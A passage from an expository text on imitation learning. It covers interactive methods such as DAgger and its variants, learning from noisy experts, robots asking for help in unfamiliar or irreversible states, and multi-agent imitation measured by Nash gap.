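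Neither guarantee limits how often the robot stops in the test environment. If the two environments have little in common, it may stop in every episode. Goel and colleagues can bound the stopping rate there only if the change in the transitions is limited.

They tested the idea on a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. In each of 20 trials, the learner had 30 demonstrations without wind and 30 state-only trajectories with wind. They replaced the search for validators with a simpler procedure, generating policies that roughly fitted the demonstrations and picking the three that differed most from the base policy in the wind. At a suitable threshold, the lander almost never handed over control without wind but reliably did in the wind. Adding validators made handovers more frequent, mainly in the wind, but this effect soon levelled off.

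### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

If the robot learns from the expert's help, it should need less help next time. DAgger, the 2011 method by Ross and colleagues, is a training procedure based on this idea. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes its steps.

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy.
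3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state that the policy visited.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the office robot starts with ten recordings without a cart and uses "east" as its fallback. In its first run with a cart, it pushes east until time runs out. The expert labels that state "north". In the next run with a cart, the robot enters the north aisle and drives east to the far end, although the expert would have turned south at the fourth column. The expert labels all the squares along the way, including "south" for the last one. After that, the robot can get round the cart.

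An ordinary recording of the expert driving round the cart would have taught the robot the detour after one encounter instead of two. But that recording wouldn't include the last square of the aisle, because this expert never goes there. DAgger thus adds the recovery examples that the demonstrations lack. It covers only the states the learner reaches, which isn't enough in a game where an opponent can steer the learner into others.

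Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. A human player labelled the steering for a racing game, and a planning program labelled the moves for Super Mario Bros. DAgger performed better than earlier methods on both.

### Why recoverability matters

DAgger's advantage depends on recoverability, meaning that one wrong action loses at most μ of return if the expert then takes over. The office robot can turn around after a wrong move, so μ is about 2. If an aisle had an open staircase, μ could be as large as the return of the whole episode.

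Let ε be the share of steps at which the learner, driving by itself, takes a different action from the expert. Now compare a run in which the expert takes over after step t with one in which the expert takes over just before it. The two runs differ only in who acts at step t. The expected returns therefore differ by at most μ times the chance of a wrong action at that step. Adding up over H steps gives

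suboptimality ≤ μεH.

The corresponding bound for behaviour cloning is εH², with ε measured in the expert's states. With 20 steps, an error rate of 1% and μ = 2, the bounds are 0.4 for DAgger and 4 for cloning. In the hard environment from the earlier lower bound, μ equals H, so DAgger's bound is also 4.

The bound doesn't guarantee that ε will be small. As Gao and colleagues point out, DAgger's better bounds assume that some policy can achieve low error in the states the learner visits, and don't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

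Foster and colleagues had shown that behaviour cloning is as good as any interactive method in the worst case if the cost of data depends on the number of labelled episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their variant of DAgger, called STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the episode, asks the expert about that state alone and updates the policy. For a deterministic expert in a class of B policies, N answers limit the suboptimality to

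μH(ln B + 2 ln(1/δ))/N,

with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a million policies, 20 steps, μ = 2 and δ = 5%, the bound for STAGGER is 0.08 after 10,000 expert answers. Ordinary recordings with the same number of labelled states contain 500 episodes, which give a bound of 0.67 for cloning. With μ = 20, the bound for STAGGER rises to 0.79 and its advantage disappears. An answer can also take more effort than a recorded step, since the expert has to judge an isolated situation. Li and Zhang's comparison favours asking as long as one answer takes much less effort than R/μ recorded steps, where R is the maximum return. In the example with μ = 2, R/μ is 10.

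The comparison used four simulated walking and running robots, with episodes of 1,000 steps. On several of these tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones. A second algorithm starts from recordings, discards the policies that contradict them, and then queries the expert. Its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee for using either recordings or queries alone.

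### An expert who makes mistakes

So far, the recordings have shown the actions the expert intended. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose intended action is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step. The learner has to match the return the expert would earn without these replacements.

Recordings are a poor source for this purpose because a slip also changes the rest of the episode. If every slip leads somewhere the error-free expert would never go, a recording stays on the intended path for H steps with probability (1 − η)ᴴ. With 10% noise, this is 12% for 20 steps and 0.003% for 100 steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed in the worst case is proportional to

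(1 − η)^(−(H + 2)).

At 10% noise, this factor is about 10 for 20 steps and about 46,000 for 100 steps. The exponential growth becomes important once η exceeds roughly 1/H, which corresponds to an average of one slip per episode. No offline method can avoid this growth, even if the learner knows how the noise works.

If the learner acts and the expert only answers questions, a wrong answer does not affect where the learner goes next. The number of episodes needed then grows at most with the square of the horizon, as long as the learner knows how the noise works. For a deterministic expert, the learner doesn't need to know this, and the requirement doesn't grow with the horizon at all. It is proportional to

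1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))²,

where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any single action. The expression in the bracket is the smallest possible lead of the right answer over the most common wrong one. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, noise increases the requirement by only about 40%.

They tested this on language models, which developers often train to imitate a stronger model. One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that made random errors 20% of the time. The other was to solve school mathematics problems, with a teacher whose answers they made more random. In both cases, training on the teacher's responses to the learner's own attempts worked much better than training on the teacher's noisy solutions. Without the added noise, the two approaches performed similarly.

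### When the expert's choices are hard to imitate

Asking can also help a learner that can't represent the expert's policy. Suppose the office expert drives round the cart by the north aisle on some days and the south aisle on others, following a complicated private rule. Both detours give a return of 4, so the robot can ignore the rule and learn only how much return to expect from each action if the expert takes over afterwards. These expected returns form the expert's *value function*, which can be much simpler than the policy.

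*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents OVI, an algorithm that never observes rewards and needs only a class of functions containing the expert's value function. OVI learns one time step at a time. At each step, it runs the policy it has learned for the earlier steps, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and then looks for actions that would score about as well as the expert's under every value function in the class.

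They also prove that, without further assumptions, any offline method, which learns from recordings alone, needs an amount of data that depends on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. A learner that matches only the expert's return may choose an equally good route that the expert never takes, such as the south aisle in the original office. It then needs to know how to continue from there, which the recordings don't show.

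OVI's guarantee requires asking the expert many questions. Halving the permitted loss multiplies the bound on the number of questions by 16, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 32, even if the maximum return stays the same. In experiments on small simulated tasks, though, OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and an offline method based on value functions with just ten rounds of questions. Its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

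### Asking only in unfamiliar states

DAgger queries the expert about every state the learner visits, including thousands that the data already cover. It also queries the expert only after the learner has acted, which is too late if the robot has driven down a staircase. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study a learner that has to avoid such errors during a single run of T steps, with no resets and no initial data. This is impossible without help. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which.

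Their algorithm trains a predictor of the expert's actions. When the predictor proposes an action, the algorithm finds the nearest earlier state for which the expert recommended that action. If that state is farther than a threshold r from the current one, the robot asks the expert and follows the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. To improve the predictor, the robot also asks at random times.

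The guarantee assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that if the robot takes the expert's action for one state in a different state, the harm is at most L times the distance between the two states. A wrong prediction that passes the check can therefore cause harm of at most Lr. A smaller r makes the robot safer but requires more expert answers, on the order of 1/rⁿ to cover an n-dimensional space.

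With the best balance, the number of questions and the total loss of reward relative to the expert both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, so both shrink toward zero as a share of the run as T grows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had already covered how to avoid irreparable errors, but not how to earn other rewards. The table shows the share of steps with a question at this growth rate, leaving out constants.

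| Dimensions of the state | After a million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 7 | 42% | 27% |

After a billion steps, a robot arm with seven joints would still be asking the expert for help at more than a quarter of steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce how often it asks. The algorithm also needs a distance measure that correctly reflects which states call for the same action, and reliably detecting unfamiliar states is still an unsolved problem.

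### How many questions this saves

Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, use a similar rule to reduce the number of labels needed. Their method, CRSAIL, lets the learner finish an episode and then asks the expert only about states far from the labelled data, measured by the distance to the fifth-nearest labelled state. The expert therefore doesn't have to stand by during the episode, but the answers can't prevent an accident during it.

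Firouzkouhi and colleagues set the threshold once, by applying conformal prediction to the distances of the states that the first cloned policy visits. On two of their three tasks, 93% of those states were beyond the threshold, so the method initially queries the expert about nearly every state. The share falls as the labelled data grow and the learner stays closer to them. Conformal prediction would guarantee the initial query rate if the states were interchangeable. They treat the guarantee only as a guide because successive states of a changing policy are not interchangeable.

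The table shows the number of questions on three simulated tasks as a percentage of DAgger's. EnsembleDAgger uses disagreement between several trained networks, and ThriftyDAgger combines that disagreement with an estimate of risk.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10.0 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 54.2 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
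| Hopping on one leg | 86.2 | 27.6 | 36.7 |

CRSAIL reached the expert's level in 74 of 75 training runs. It saved less on the hopping task. The expert itself usually falls after a few hops there, so being close to the expert's states is a weaker sign that the learner is doing well.

### When a robot should hand over

On a real robot, the expert usually takes control instead of labelling single states, and the timing of the handover affects what the robot learns. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a simulated task that involves opening a drawer. The robot struggled later in the task, when it had to grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose. With the same number of expert actions for training, its success rate afterwards was 42% if the expert took over at the start and 78% if the expert took over at step 80. An early handover uses much of the expert's effort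 on movements the robot can already do.

A late handover also wastes effort, because the expert first has to undo the robot's mistake. In 12 of 15 comparisons, a policy trained on handovers after a failure did worse than one trained on the same number of expert actions from complete demonstrations. An automatic rule identified failures in these tests, so human supervisors might time the handovers better.

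TimelyDAgger triggers a handover when the signals inside the policy's network no longer resemble those from successful demonstrations. It then adjusts the threshold so that the next handover comes earlier if the expert began by reversing the robot's last movement, and later if the expert did what the policy would have done anyway. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and also did best on a real robot plugging in a cable at two unfamiliar positions.

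*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) monitors the robot's progress instead of how familiar the scene looks, because a robot can fail in a familiar scene and an unfamiliar one can still be easy. A separate model, trained on many tasks, uses the camera images to estimate how much of the task is complete. The robot calls for help if the estimate drops sharply, for example because the robot has let go of an object, or if the estimate stops rising for a longer period.

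With the best setting for each of four simulated tasks, the rule had an accuracy of at least 0.96, measured as the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it left alone. The rule doesn't depend on the policy, so it needs no adjustment after each round of training. Li and colleagues used the same settings on four tasks with a real robot arm. But the rule can react only after something has gone wrong. This is early enough if the robot drops a block, because the expert can pick it up again, but too late if the error can't be undone.

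## When an opponent can steer the policy into unvisited states

DAgger collects the expert's answers in the states the learner reaches. But in a game, an opponent can change a single move and lead the learner into a state that neither the expert nor the learner has visited.

### Two players with opposite aims

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, both players choose an action at each step, the two actions together determine the next state, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 earns. Let V(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected return when the players follow the policies π₁ and π₂. When player 2's policy is fixed, player 1 faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and a *best response* is a policy that maximizes player 1's expected return in that process. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other's.

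The recordings come from two experts who play an equilibrium, and the learner has to return a policy for each player. The Nash gap, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, is then

V(best response to π₂, π₂) − V(π₁, best response to π₁).

Recordings of experts playing an equilibrium show what happens when nobody deviates. Experts often stick to the equilibrium because the other players would punish a deviation, but the recordings don't show how.

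### A settlement and a duel

Suppose player 2 moves first and can either settle or start a duel. Settling gives player 1 a payoff of 1/6 and ends the game. In the duel, both players choose an action at the same time, and player 1 receives the following payoff.

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes up | 3 | −1 |
| Player 1 goes down | −1 | 1 |

If player 1 goes up with probability p in the duel, player 1's expected payoff is 4p − 1 against "left" and 1 − 2p against "right". Player 2 picks whichever is smaller, so player 1 does best by making them equal at p = 1/3, which gives an expected payoff of 1/3. Player 2 prefers to settle, which gives player 1 only 1/6, so the expert always settles and no recording contains the duel.

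In the duel, a cloned player 1 with the uniform fallback goes up half the time. This earns 1 against "left" but 0 against "right", so player 2 can start the duel, go right and lose nothing. The cloned player 2 always settles, so player 1 can't gain by switching. The Nash gap is therefore 1/6 however many recordings there are, even though the missing mass and the suboptimality are both zero.

| Player 1's probability of "up" | Payoff against "left" | Payoff against "right" | Player 2's best choice | Nash gap |
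|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | Duel, left | 7/6 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Settle | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | Duel, right | 1/6 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | Duel, right | 7/6 |

Player 1 doesn't need the exact equilibrium, because any probability between 7/24 and 5/12 (about 29% to 42%) guarantees at least 1/6 in the duel and removes player 2's reason to start it.

If the duel were rock-paper-scissors, the uniform fallback would not reduce the policy's return. Choosing each action with probability 1/3 is the equilibrium strategy in that game, and it earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does. Player 2 would settle only for a payoff of at least 0, so it could not gain by starting the duel.

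A learner can't tell from the recordings which kind of duel the players avoided. If the payoffs 3 and 1 in the first duel are swapped, the experts still settle, so the recordings are identical. But player 1 now has to go up between 58% and 71% of the time to avoid a gap, and no single probability avoids one in both versions. The uniform fallback has a gap of 1/6 in each version, and every other rule has a larger gap in one of them. The uniform rule is therefore the best choice in the worst case, but more recordings from the same experts can't close its gap.

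### Matching the experts' return is the easy part

Tang, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, distinguished between matching the experts' return and leaving the players no reason to deviate. They measured the first by the value gap, which is the shortfall in return, and the second by regret, which is the most a player could gain by deviating. The value gap behaves much as it does with a single learner, but regret can grow with the horizon even when imitation is perfect in the visited states, and they gave the first example of this.

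In their example, two players share the same reward, and one of them can deviate into a state that the experts never visit. The recordings don't show what the experts would do there, and an imitator that picks the wrong action gives the other player a reason to deviate. (Their main analysis covers correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate through a shared signal, but the same proofs work for Nash equilibria.)

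The problem disappears if the experts visit every state and the learner copies them exactly. Bergerault and colleagues show that the learner has to match the experts' actions as well as how often they visit each state. In a three-state game, they describe learned policies that match the visit frequencies but not the actions. These policies have a Nash gap of at least 5/3 of the effective horizon, or 33 for an effective horizon of 20 steps.

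Tang and colleagues proposed two algorithms. MALICE works from recordings alone but requires the experts to visit every state, while BLADES doesn't need this coverage but has to query the experts. Both keep the regret proportional to the product of the imitation error, the horizon and the recoverability constant. But they examine every deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion deterministic deviations. The analysis starts from a given imitation error, so it doesn't determine how many recordings the learner needs.

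### How far a deviation leads from the recordings

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, supplied that number for behaviour cloning with the uniform fallback. With S states, at most A actions per player, an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) and N recordings, the Nash gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C · 8/(1 − γ)² · √(SA/N) · ln(2S/δ).

C is a concentrability coefficient for deviations. Against the expert player 2, the most player 1 can earn is the equilibrium value, which the expert player 1 already earns. If player 1 instead plays a best response to the learned player 2, any return above that value must come from differences between the learned player 2 and the expert one in the states this deviation leads to. The recordings cover only the states that two experts visit together, so the proof multiplies the differences measured there by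 the largest ratio between how often a state occurs under the deviation and how often it occurs in the recordings. C is the sum of this ratio and the corresponding one for player 2's deviation.

In the duel game, player 2's best response to the cloned player 1 leads to a state that the experts never visit, so C is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

Even with good coverage, the bound is too loose for practical use. With 51 states, four actions, an effective horizon of 20 and δ = 5%, it stays above the largest possible gap, 40, until there are about 300 million recordings. This assumes both ratios are 1. The bound is more useful for showing what the loss depends on. Since C multiplies 1/√N, a C ten times larger requires a hundred times as many recordings for the same bound.

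### Unlimited data and a perfect map

Freihaut and colleagues also prove that in some games, every method that learns from recordings alone fails, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the transitions. In their example, the experts' first pair of actions leads to a path where neither player earns anything. If either player deviates, both arrive at a gate, where each has at least three actions, including a safe one that ensures the player who takes it can't lose. If neither takes it, one player earns 1 and the other loses 1 in every later step.

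The experts never go to the gate, so the recordings don't show which action is safe there. If player 1 chooses uniformly among three actions, it picks a wrong one two times in three. Player 2 has an action that wins in all of those cases, so it takes an average of 2/3 per step from player 1 for the rest of the game. The Nash gap is therefore proportional to the effective horizon.

In the shared-reward example from 2024, a learner with a map could avoid the problem by choosing the action that leads back to recorded states. Here, every pair of actions at the gate leads to a different unrecorded state, so the map gives the learner no reason to prefer one action over another.

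With a single learner, knowing the transitions improves the worst-case guarantee, while querying the expert does not. Freihaut and colleagues point out that this reverses in games, where knowing the transitions may not help, but querying the expert in unvisited states can remove the gap.

### Deviations that would fail against an expert

A player loses nothing by going to the gate, even against an expert, because the expert takes the safe action and nobody earns anything either way. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* calls such a deviation *rational* because it is as good a response to the experts as their own path. A designer might hope that covering all states reachable by rational deviations would be enough, since a sensible opponent would have no reason to go anywhere else.

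The duel shows why it isn't enough. Starting the duel is an irrational deviation because, against an expert, player 2 would lose 1/3 instead of 1/6. Against the cloned player 1, the same move reduces player 2's loss from 1/6 to zero. The opponent only has to respond well to the policy it faces, which may have weaknesses that no expert has.

Cloning never approaches the expert's policy in a state that the recordings leave out. Freihaut and colleagues had suggested that, with unlimited data, C approaches the value it has for the experts' own policies, so they expected cloning to work well if each expert's policy was the only best response to the other's. In the duel game, C is as small as it can be for the experts' own policies, but the gap remains.

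The October 2025 analysis replaces this coefficient with C_max, the largest ratio over best responses to every policy the learner might return. It proves that any method that learns only from recordings needs on the order of C_max/ε² recordings to reduce the Nash gap to ε. Cloning needs on the order of C_max²/ε², ignoring factors for the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Both requirements scale as 1/ε², so no other method that learns only from recordings can improve on cloning's dependence on ε. The paper also concludes that if C_max is infinite, the gap can be at least (H − 1)/60, which grows with the horizon H.

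The game in that proof resembles the duel, except that the settlement is worth 0. The uniform fallback guarantees player 1 exactly 0 in the duel, so player 2 gains nothing by deviating, and the gap of the whole game is zero. The proof measures the gap inside the unvisited state, as if play began there. With a settlement of 1/6, the loss appears in the whole game, and the mirrored version shows that no fallback rule avoids it. If the duel repeats for the remaining H − 1 steps and the settlement is worth 1/6 at each step, the gap is (H − 1)/6.

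A dataset can cover irrational deviations if someone has the experts play them out. Suppose the experts play the duel in 1% of recordings, so the ratio for that state is 100. The cloned player 1 then copies the observed frequency of "up", and the gap vanishes only if that frequency is between 29% and 42%. With 500 recorded duels, the frequency falls in this range in about 98% of datasets, but collecting that many duels takes 50,000 recordings.

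It is hard to know in advance whether a dataset is good enough. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* notes that C_max is difficult to calculate even for simple grid games.

### Asking about the states an opponent could reach

An interactive learner can ask the experts what they would do after a deviation. Choosing which deviations to ask about is difficult because the learner doesn't observe rewards, so it can't work out how an opponent would exploit it.

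Freihaut and colleagues propose two algorithms. MAIL-BRO requires a best-response oracle, a program that returns the most damaging opponent for any policy. In each round, it does the following for both players:

1. Ask the oracle for a best response to the player's current policy.
2. Play the two against each other and pick a state from the resulting game.
3. Ask the expert for an action in that state.
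4. Make that action more likely in the player's policy, and the others less likely.

At the end, it returns the policies from a randomly chosen round. In the first round, the oracle would send player 1, whose policy is uniform, into the duel, and the expert's answers would gradually move the probability of "up" towards 1/3.

MURMAIL needs no oracle. It searches for the opponent that most often leads the learner into states where the learner and the expert choose differently, rather than the most damaging opponent. The learner can find this opponent by reinforcement learning with an artificial reward, the squared distance between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's. The expert's probabilities are unknown, but the learner can estimate the distance without bias by asking the expert for two actions in the same state. To compute the estimate, it takes 1 if the two actions match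 and 0 if they don't, subtracts twice the learner's probability of the first action, and adds the sum of the learner's squared probabilities. In the duel, the expert's two actions match 5/9 of the time, so for a uniform learner the estimate averages 5/9 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/18, which is the true squared distance.

MURMAIL has to query the expert many more times than MAIL-BRO because it trains a new opponent for each player in every round, using an artificial reward computed from the expert's answers. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* reduces the number of queries with MAIL-WARM, which does all of its exploratory training once, at the start. For every state and time step, it keeps one player fixed as the expert and trains the other to reach that state at that step as often as possible. It then runs these exploring policies against the expert, records the expert's actions and clones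 them. The dataset covers every state that any opponent could reach with more than a small probability. The concentrability coefficient over these states and the opponent's actions there is at most 2SAH, which is 8,000 for 50 states (S), four actions (A) and 20 steps (H). This bound is large, but it holds in every game and doesn't grow as the permitted gap shrinks.

| Method | Source of data | Data needed if the permitted gap is halved | Do the experts have to cover deviations? |
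|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recordings | 4 times as much | Yes |
| MAIL-BRO | Questions and an oracle | 16 times as much | No |
| MURMAIL | Questions | 256 times as much | No |
| MAIL-WARM | Questions | 4 times as much | No |

These factors come from upper bounds. The 2025 analysis also proves that no interactive method can do better than a factor of 4, because even a single duel takes that many answers to learn.

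Freihaut and colleagues tested cloning and MURMAIL, but not MAIL-BRO, on a small version of the game with the gate. That game has a second equilibrium that passes through the gate, and the experts can mix the two. When the experts used both equally often, cloning reduced the gap faster than MURMAIL did. When the experts always avoided the gate, more recordings did not reduce the cloned policies' gap, while MURMAIL's gap fell.

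A later test compared cloning, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM in a race on a three-by-three grid, where the first player to reach a corner earns 1 and the other loses 1. Cloning again stopped improving, though the remaining gap was smaller when the experts mixed several equilibria. The two interactive methods, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, kept improving, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer expert queries.

### Carrying knowledge over to similar states

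All these results treat each state as unrelated to the others. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) instead describe each state and action by a list of d numerical features. They assume that when the other player is an expert, the rewards and transitions are linear functions of these features, and that the features can also represent the experts' policies.

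Coverage then depends on features instead of states. Let φ be the average feature vector along a deviation, and Λ the average of φφᵀ over the recordings. The coefficient is

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

taking the largest value over time steps and deviations. Suppose half of the recorded actions have features (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). A deviation to an unvisited state with features (0.5, 0.5) has a coefficient of 1, although the ratio of visits is infinite. If the unvisited state has a third feature that never appears in the recordings, the new coefficient is infinite too.

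Cloning needs a number of recordings proportional to d and to the square of this coefficient, but not to the number of states. Features that are too coarse make the coefficient small without helping cloning. For example, if every state and action had the same single feature, the coefficient would be 1 in every game, but the features could not describe where actions lead.

Viano and colleagues tried three sets of features in the grid race. With a separate feature for every state and action, 288 in all, cloning fitted the recordings perfectly but still had a large gap. The same happened with 80 features describing the players' relative positions. With 262 features from a linear neural network, the gap fell to zero. The number of features therefore doesn't explain the difference, and the researchers acknowledge that good features are hard to find.

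The interactive algorithm doesn't depend on coverage. It trains an opponent to reach feature combinations missing from the data so far, and queries the expert for actions there. The number of queries grows with d⁴ instead of the number of states. In the grid race, the algorithm closed the gap for each of the two feature sets that had failed under cloning.

They also built a version with deep neural networks, using perfect solvers as the experts. In noughts and crosses, this version reduced the Nash gap, while plain cloning did not. In Connect Four, where the first player can always win with perfect play, they measured how often the learned first player won against an approximate best response, trained to beat the learned policy, and against a solver with increasing amounts of noise.

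| Opponent | Cloning from recordings | Cloning after exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

Exploration helps against every opponent, but the learned policy still has weaknesses. An opponent trained to find them avoids defeat in about four out of five games, even though the policy could have won every game.

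### When the expert's policy is best against anyone

Some games don't require this extra coverage. A policy is *dominant* if no other policy does better, whatever the other players do. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding what the item is worth to you is dominant.

Bergerault and colleagues show that if every expert's policy is dominant, cloning has a guarantee even when some states are missing from the recordings. With n players and an imitation error of ε in the experts' states, the Nash gap is at most

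2nε/(1 − γ)².

Each player's best response to the learned policies is then the expert's policy. The most a player can gain by switching is therefore the return of the expert's policy against the other learned policies, minus the player's current return. Both returns are close to the experts' own if the learned policies rarely err in the experts' states. With two players, an effective horizon of 20 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1.6.

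(The bound is on the largest gain of any single player, and the sum of all the gains is at most n times as large.)

The bound extends to other games if we add a term δ(ε) to 2nε, which measures how much a player's best response can change, in the experts' states, when the other players' policies are off by ε. This term is zero with dominant policies. In the duel game, the cloned player 1 makes no errors in the states the experts visit, but player 2's best response still changes from always settling to always starting the duel, so δ(ε) stays large even with perfect imitation in those states.

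Bergerault and colleagues suggest that rewarding players for some randomness can make best responses change more gradually, which would keep the extra term small. But they also prove that, even if the rules and rewards of a general two-player game are fully known, finding the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given imitation error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, for which no efficient method is known.
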